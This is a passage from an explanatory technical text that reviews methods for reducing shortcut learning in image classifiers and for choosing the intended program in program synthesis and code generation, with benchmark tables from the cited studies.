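In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several sources and test it on data from a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped to develop IRM, compared many methods for this problem in their 2021 benchmark, DomainBed, and tuned each method equally. Ordinary training matched the specialised methods. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ordinary training was state of the art when combined with then-current models and data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping).

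The Waterbirds methods probably achieved much larger improvements because they use group labels, which directly identify the cases where the shortcut fails. Knowing only which source each example came from is much less informative.

Group labels matter even for methods that don't use them in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with JTT and two similar methods. CVaR DRO concentrates on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to examples on which this network does poorly. They chose each method's settings either by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy, which doesn't. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test data.

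| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When JTT is tuned without group labels, its results are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training with standard settings. Learning from mistakes is useful, but JTT still needs people to provide group labels for tuning, which show which mistakes matter.

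Relatively few labels may be enough to choose a method's settings. JTT did as well on Waterbirds when tuned with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, as with all of it. With a twentieth, its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. Only about 14 of the 119 pictures would show waterbirds on land, so one extra mistake would change that group's score by about seven points. A set this small can therefore help to choose only between very different settings.

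Some researchers without group labels use worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary class labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does this to make comparisons fair. How useful the metric is depends on the validation data. If the data were as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, a rule that classifies birds by background would score 95% on both classes, so worst-class accuracy would not reveal the problem. It would on the balanced validation set, where the same rule scores 50% on both.

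Tuning also makes it hard to compare results between papers. On the worst Waterbirds group, ordinary training scored 60.0% with standard settings in the study by Sagawa and colleagues, but 72.6% in the JTT study and 74.9% in the last-layer study. A new method could therefore beat the first baseline by ten points and still score below the other two.

Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy is a form of selection by stress test. The same approach can help choose between training runs if at least one run has the intended behaviour. It would not have fixed BERT's errors on passive sentences, because all 100 models failed on them. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so the chosen model needs a fresh stress test before anyone relies on its score.

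### Changing the data

A more direct remedy is to make the shortcut less useful through counterfactual edits, in which a designer changes only one property of an example. For instance, the designer can move a waterbird from a lake to a forest without changing its label, which trains the network not to rely on the background. The designer can also keep the lake but replace the bird and its label, which trains the network to rely on the bird.

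Ye and colleagues describe several methods that automate such edits. Some rewrite sentences, while Decompose-and-Compose divides images into causal and non-causal parts and recombines them. The software still has to identify which parts are causal, so automation only moves the problem to an earlier step. Edits can also leave traces that become new cues.

A designer who can collect enough rare cases to balance the data may not need a special training method. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, ordinary training on data with half of the birds on the wrong background did about as well on the worst group as group DRO did on the skewed data.

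Methods for reducing reliance on a spurious correlation work much better when the training data includes some exceptions to that correlation, even if the methods look for the exceptions automatically. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares results on Waterbirds with and without such exceptions.

| Method | Worst group, 5% exceptions | Worst group, no exceptions |
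|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |

Each method lost between 15 and 19 points. Both specialised methods still did better than ordinary training, perhaps because they give more weight to pictures with less clear backgrounds.

When new data are too expensive, designers can rebalance the data they have. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that, in very large networks, discarding examples from common groups works better than giving more weight to rare ones. A large network can memorise a few rare examples however heavily they are weighted. They also cite a 2024 study by LaBonte and colleagues, in which repeating or upweighting rare groups sometimes reduced worst-group accuracy later in training. Discarding data could also fail, depending on the sizes of the groups, and combining the two approaches worked better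 than either alone.

### Recent comparisons and larger models

Newer studies still use these methods as baselines. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls group DRO with early stopping the most competitive version of that method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates its baselines by whether they need group labels for training, for validation only, or not at all. This makes the comparison fairer, since a method with more information should do better.

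Group DRO remains a strong choice when all the training data have reliable group labels. When only a small set has them, last-layer retraining does about as well on most of these tests and takes far less computation, provided the network has already learned the core cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a 2023 extension by Qiu and colleagues that needs fewer group labels. It retrains the last layer on withheld examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss. When the shortcut is unknown, no choice is comparably reliable, because there is no sound way to tune the methods.

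Both recent studies use ResNet-50, a network design about ten years old, for Waterbirds and CelebA. Their rankings may not apply to today's largest models.

Larger models alone do not seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests zero-shot classifiers, which match pictures to written descriptions of the classes without training on the task. It measures their accuracy on ImageNet and their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, a city car usually appears in front of a city scene and near an object such as a traffic light, while a country car might appear near a cow. A model therefore has two shortcuts available, and one that ignores the background can still rely on the object.

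Group labels also become less practical as the number of shortcuts grows. Two classes and two shortcut cues that each take two values make eight groups. Ten such cues would make 2,048 groups, many of them empty. A general-purpose model may have far more than ten possible shortcuts, and its designers can label groups only for the ones they have thought of.

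## Trials of methods for choosing the intended program

The most successful methods on Waterbirds used labels that showed where the shortcut fails. A synthesiser that has found many programs that fit the user's examples also needs information beyond those examples to choose the intended one. It can get this information from past tasks, the rest of the user's data, a fuller specification, or the user's answers to questions.

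### Ranking programs by their text and their behaviour

Flash Fill and several related tools led to PROSE, a Microsoft software library. PROSE scores the programs that fit the examples and returns the highest-scoring one. Its engineers wrote the scoring rules by hand, mostly to favour short, simple programs.

A synthesiser can also learn from past tasks how to rank candidate programs, as the repair tool Prophet does from human patches. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, trained such a ranking on about 75 real data-cleaning tasks and tested it on about 300 others. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct.

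| How the program was chosen | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking | 69.2% | 91.4% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Shortest program | 2.4% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Random choice | 14.2% | 53.7% | 77.0% | 86.6% |

With one example, choosing the shortest program did worse than choosing at random, probably because a constant such as "1993" is often the shortest program that fits. A second example usually rules out constants, and by the fourth example the learned ranking was only about four points ahead of choosing the shortest program.

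Small differences in this table may not mean much. Gulwani and Jain also report how often a correct program was among the top five. With two or more examples, these figures for the learned ranking are lower than its figures for the top program alone, which is impossible if both come from the same ranking on the same tasks.

Ranking programs by their text alone can miss mistakes that a person would notice at once. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a user who wants to put "Dr." in front of a column of names and gives the example "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca". PROSE avoided constants where it could, so it copied the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca". On the next row, its program produced "Do. Oliver".

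Ellis and Gulwani therefore added information about what each program does. The faulty program copies the first letter of the name and then the whole name, but intended programs seldom copy overlapping parts of the input. The method also runs each candidate on the rows where the user has not given an output. It summarises the results with patterns, such as "four digits", and prefers programs whose outputs fit a few patterns without outliers.

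In the bibliography task, the program "first number" returns 1993, 64 and 1992, and the 64 stands out because it has only two digits. A program that looks for a year always returns four digits. The constant "1993" does too, but the method also penalizes programs whose output never varies.

Ellis and Gulwani tested their rankings on 447 text-transformation and 488 text-extraction tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which every output was correct.

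| Ranking | Transformation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE's hand-written rules | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned from program text | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned from outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Learned from all the information | 83.5% | 69.2% |

The comparison favours PROSE, because its engineers had tuned its rules to the test tasks, while those tasks were withheld from the learned rankings' training. The improvement on transformation tasks is convincing, but on extraction tasks it is 3.4 points, with an uncertainty of about two points. These figures apply only when a correct program is available to choose, because the researchers added examples until one appeared among PROSE's top 1,000.

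Plausible outputs can still be wrong. If an entry reads "Pages 12, 1987 (reprint 2001)", both 1987 and 2001 look like years, and only the user knows which one to extract.

### Asking about a distinguishing input

A distinguishing input is one on which two programs that fit the examples give different outputs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presents a synthesiser that uses such inputs to find programs without loops. A constraint solver finds a program that fits the examples, then looks for a second one and an input that distinguishes the two. An oracle, meaning any source of correct outputs, supplies the output for that input, and the pair becomes a new example. The process repeats until the solver finds no more distinguishing inputs.

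In the bibliography task, the user can be the oracle. The table lists the four wrong programs discussed earlier and a fifth candidate, which extracts the first four-digit number. All five return 1993 for the user's original example.

| Program | "64-67, 1995" | "Pages 12, 1987 (reprint 2001)" | "1992 (1-27)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 64 | 12 | 1992 |
| Last number | 1995 | 2001 | 27 |
| First number after a comma | 1995 | 1987 | no output |
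| The constant "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| First four-digit number | 1995 | 1987 | 1992 |

Suppose the synthesiser has found only the first four programs. Its first query is "64-67, 1995", and the answer 1995 eliminates "first number" and the constant. Its second query is the reprint, and the answer 1987 eliminates "last number". The queries then stop because only one program remains, but that program is wrong because it returns nothing for "1992 (1-27)". Distinguishing inputs can identify the correct program only if the synthesiser has already found it.

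The choice of question matters too. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, a 2025 paper, chooses questions by their expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty. If all the candidates are equally likely and a share pᵢ of them gives answer i, the gain in bits is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For the five programs in the table, asking about "64-67, 1995" gains 1.37 bits, because three programs agree on 1995. Asking about either of the other entries gains 1.92 bits. Identifying one program out of five takes 2.32 bits, so no single question here is enough. A yes/no question yields at most one bit.

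The method was more accurate than its baseline on 47 programming problems from the APPS benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini and four open questions, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 87.2%, while the baseline reached 75.1%. With yes/no questions, the method reached 75.3% and the baseline 62.9%. Only part of this improvement comes from resolving ambiguity. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* acknowledges that the answers also become worked examples in the prompt, which can help a model even when the original description was clear.

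### Letting the user judge tests

Constraint solvers can't usually find distinguishing inputs for programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present a system called TiCoder that uses a language model instead. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, scoring each test by

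size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

A test that splits 20 programs into two groups of ten scores 1, while one that splits them into groups of 18 and two scores 0.11. The user says whether a test matches what they want, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "the shared elements from two lists", which doesn't specify whether to keep duplicates. The user settles the question, without reading any code, by rejecting a test whose expected output keeps them.

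In a study with 15 programmers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested four language models on two benchmarks, using a reference solution to simulate the user's answers. Within five questions, the share of first-choice programs that were correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. The simulated answers were always correct, but real users may be unsure, and Fakhoury and colleagues note that some tests are too complicated for users to check.

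### What the user's choice of example reveals

People usually choose examples that they expect to be helpful. Linguists use the term pragmatics for the study of how listeners take such choices into account. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, turned this idea into a way of ranking programs:

1. A literal synthesiser gives equal probability to every program that fits the example.
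2. A model of the user picks an example with a probability proportional to the literal synthesiser's chance of guessing the intended program from it.
3. A pragmatic synthesiser ranks each program by how likely a user who wanted it would have been to give this example.

We can work this out by hand for three of the bibliography programs. The table shows how likely the modelled user is to give each example, depending on which program they want.

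| Example | Wants first number | Wants last number | Wants first four-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Missing page numbers, 1993" → 1993 | 18% | 18% | 25% |
| "64-67, 1995" → 1995 | 0% | 27% | 37.5% |
| "64-67, 1995" → 64 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| "1992 (1-27)" → 1992 | 27% | 0% | 37.5% |
| "1992 (1-27)" → 27 | 0% | 55% | 0% |

If a user wants the last number, the literal synthesiser guesses correctly with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on which of the three possible examples the user gives. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives 18%, 27% and 55%.

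Suppose the user gives "64-67, 1995" → 1995. A literal synthesiser can't choose between "last number" and "first four-digit number". A pragmatic one compares how likely a user would be to give this example for each program, 27% and 37.5% respectively, and gives the four-digit program a probability of 58%. A user who wanted the last number could have shown "1992 (1-27)" → 27, which rules out the four-digit program.

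Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to communicate patterns by placing symbols on a grid, one at a time, until a synthesiser guessed the pattern. There were 17,976 possible patterns. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic synthesiser than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic one easier to use.

The pragmatic synthesiser's advantage over an ordinary ranking seems smaller. A simulated user needed 3.34 symbols on average with the pragmatic synthesiser and 3.8 with a hand-written ranking that put simpler patterns first. Even this comparison was biased towards the pragmatic synthesiser, because the simulated user chose symbols in exactly the way that synthesiser assumed.

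Comparing every program with every possible example is impractical in a larger language. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) trained one network to write examples and another to write programs. Each round, they sampled programs and examples, used a small table like the one above to pick the most informative examples, and trained both networks on those examples.

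One trial compared three synthesisers of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Eleven people described patterns to them using up to ten examples each. The synthesiser trained on random examples found the right pattern 43.4% of the time, and the pragmatic one 66.1%. A third, trained on 400 sets of examples written by people, reached 58.7%. The standard errors are over four points, so the pragmatic synthesiser's lead over the third could be due to chance.

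In one case, the user's only example was a 4 followed by a long row of As. The literal synthesiser returned "a 4 and at least one A", while the pragmatic one correctly returned "a 4 and at least two As". Someone who wanted to allow a single A would probably have shown "4A". *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to requests in ordinary language by comparing pairs of programs sampled from a language model.

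All of this depends on the user choosing the example deliberately. A user who fills in the top cell of a column may simply have started there, and a synthesiser that treats this as a hint could choose the wrong program.

### Agreement among candidates

When nobody is available to answer questions, a system can compare the candidate programs with each other. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, ran its candidates on generated inputs and grouped those that behaved alike. It then submitted programs from the largest groups, on the theory that correct programs all behave the same way while wrong ones differ from each other.

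CodeT, also from 2022, has a language model write tests with expected outputs as well as programs. It groups programs that pass the same tests and gives each group the score

number of programs × number of tests they pass

If 12 programs pass the same five tests and six others pass the same eight, CodeT scores the first group 60 (12 × 5) and the second 48 (6 × 8). It therefore picks a program from the first group, even though those programs pass fewer tests. In the original experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, CodeT raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%.

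Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the candidates make different mistakes. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a task to remove repeated edges from a graph. The description could be read in two ways, but it came with an example that made the intended reading clear. All 20 programs sampled from DeepSeek-V3 still followed the wrong reading, and they behaved identically.

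Neither voting nor a search for distinguishing inputs could have helped there, since no input separated the programs. Generated tests may not help either, because a model that has misread the description may repeat the mistake in its tests. Fakhoury and colleagues argue that users have no more reason to trust a program chosen by CodeT than one taken directly from the model, because nobody has checked the chosen program against what the users want.

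The ARC puzzles are a useful test case because each comes with examples that can rule out wrong programs. The solver also needs the right output for only one new grid, so it can choose the most common output among the candidate programs, even if those programs would give different outputs on other grids. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared networks that write Python programs with networks of the same design that predict the output grid directly.

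The two kinds of network solved different puzzles, despite training on the same problems. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual patterns. The combined system used a program when one fitted the examples and a direct prediction otherwise. Checking programs against the examples is useful, but a program can fit them all and still be wrong, like the rule that sorted objects by the digits for their colours.

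### More tests, but unknown answers

Software can easily generate thousands of extra inputs for a faulty program. Determining the correct outputs is hard, and testers call this the oracle problem. Test generators often avoid it by recording the program's current outputs and treating them as correct.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) explains when this works. Suppose a function should return x + 1 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 and x − 1 for all others, but a faulty version always returns x − 1. A repair tool has to find the range in which to return x + 1.

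If the tool chooses 1 to 9, it breaks 8 and 9, which were right before. A generated test for 8 exposes this regression because it records the old, correct output. If the tool chooses 1 to 6, it leaves 7 broken, and the incomplete repair passes a generated test for 7 because that test records the old, wrong output.

The researchers tested this on 224 bugs in Java programs from the Defects4J collection. Their repair tool, Nopol, which searches for changes to conditions, produced a plausible patch for 42 of the bugs. They then generated extra tests and ran Nopol again, discarding any test that would have made a repair impossible, since it had probably recorded a wrong output.

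| Problem in the original patch | Patches affected | Less severe with extra tests | More severe with extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| Did not fix the whole bug | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The extra tests also introduced a regression into one patch that had none before. Overall, they were good at preventing regressions but had little effect on incomplete repairs.

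The generated tests were also poor at showing that a patch was correct. After the researchers corrected the tests' recorded outputs using the developers' fixes, 16 of the original patches passed every test. When the researchers read the code, they found that 14 of the 16 were wrong.

### Proofs and reference programs

When engineers can write the specification as a logical formula, as in counterexample-guided synthesis, a proof that the program satisfies it covers every input in the formula's scope, including inputs nobody thought to test.

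The formula itself may still be wrong or incomplete. For instance, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order". Adding "the output contains the same items as the input" rules out that program, but if the items are customers sorted by age, the order of two customers of the same age remains unspecified.

*LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system that writes rules for network equipment. A language model drafts each new rule, and a verifier checks it against a formal specification and returns any errors to the model. The rule's effect also depends on where it goes among the existing rules, so the system asks the user how the network should behave in particular cases. The paper argues that even a perfect program-writing model could not determine an intention the user had not expressed.

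An existing program can also serve as the specification. Engineers translating software into another language can run the old version on any input to get the expected output, which largely solves the oracle problem. Jha and colleagues used synthesis in a related way to produce readable versions of deliberately obscured malware.

Matching an old program means copying its bugs too, unless someone decides which behaviour to change. Comparing outputs checks only the inputs that the engineers try, and may miss differences in speed or memory use. New features have no old behaviour to compare against.

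### Coding models that ask questions

Most people who request software describe it in words and leave out details. A model could ask for those details, but only if it notices they are missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incomplete descriptions, and reported that the models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones.

Two trials from 2026 instead told models to ask questions before writing code. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 250 SWE-bench Verified problem reports. One model wrote questions, GPT-5 answered them using the complete report, and a third model wrote the patch. The researchers also trained CLARITI, a small question-writing model, by rewarding it for asking about useful information that the full report contained.

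*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 larger tasks based on freelance jobs from the website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A model talked to a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The table gives the share of tasks completed successfully.

| Model writing the code | Source of questions | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
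| Seed OSS 36B | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Seed OSS 36B | CLARITI | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | itself | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | itself | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions helped a great deal in both trials. In *SWE-Clar*, though, scores without questions were very low partly because the tests require specific output formats and ways of running the software, which a model could hardly guess. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning these details, and the rest from understanding what the client wants the software to do.

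CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three tasks out of 250, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. It asked more often about error messages and other signs of the failure, which the researchers had found to be the most useful information.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions harm performance. When they removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable about as often (33.9%) and led to a success rate of 29.6%, so something else about the questions must have changed as well.

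A model that asks questions can still misunderstand the answers or fail to implement them. Li and colleagues separately quizzed each model on the client's requirements after the conversation. Of the requirements that were missing at first but later fully explained by the client, the models got 2.8–6.4% wrong. For a further 6.1–7.8% of all requirements, a model explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the tests.

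GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects in *SWE-Clar*, the most of the nine models. Claude Opus 5 completed 63%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 projects after asking questions and 25 when given the full requirements, so roughly half of the 51 failures seem to come from information it still lacked.

Both trials used simulated users who had the complete requirements from the start, which real clients may not have. In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 30.8% came up later. Clients may not have thought of some of these at the start, in which case no question at that point could have uncovered them.
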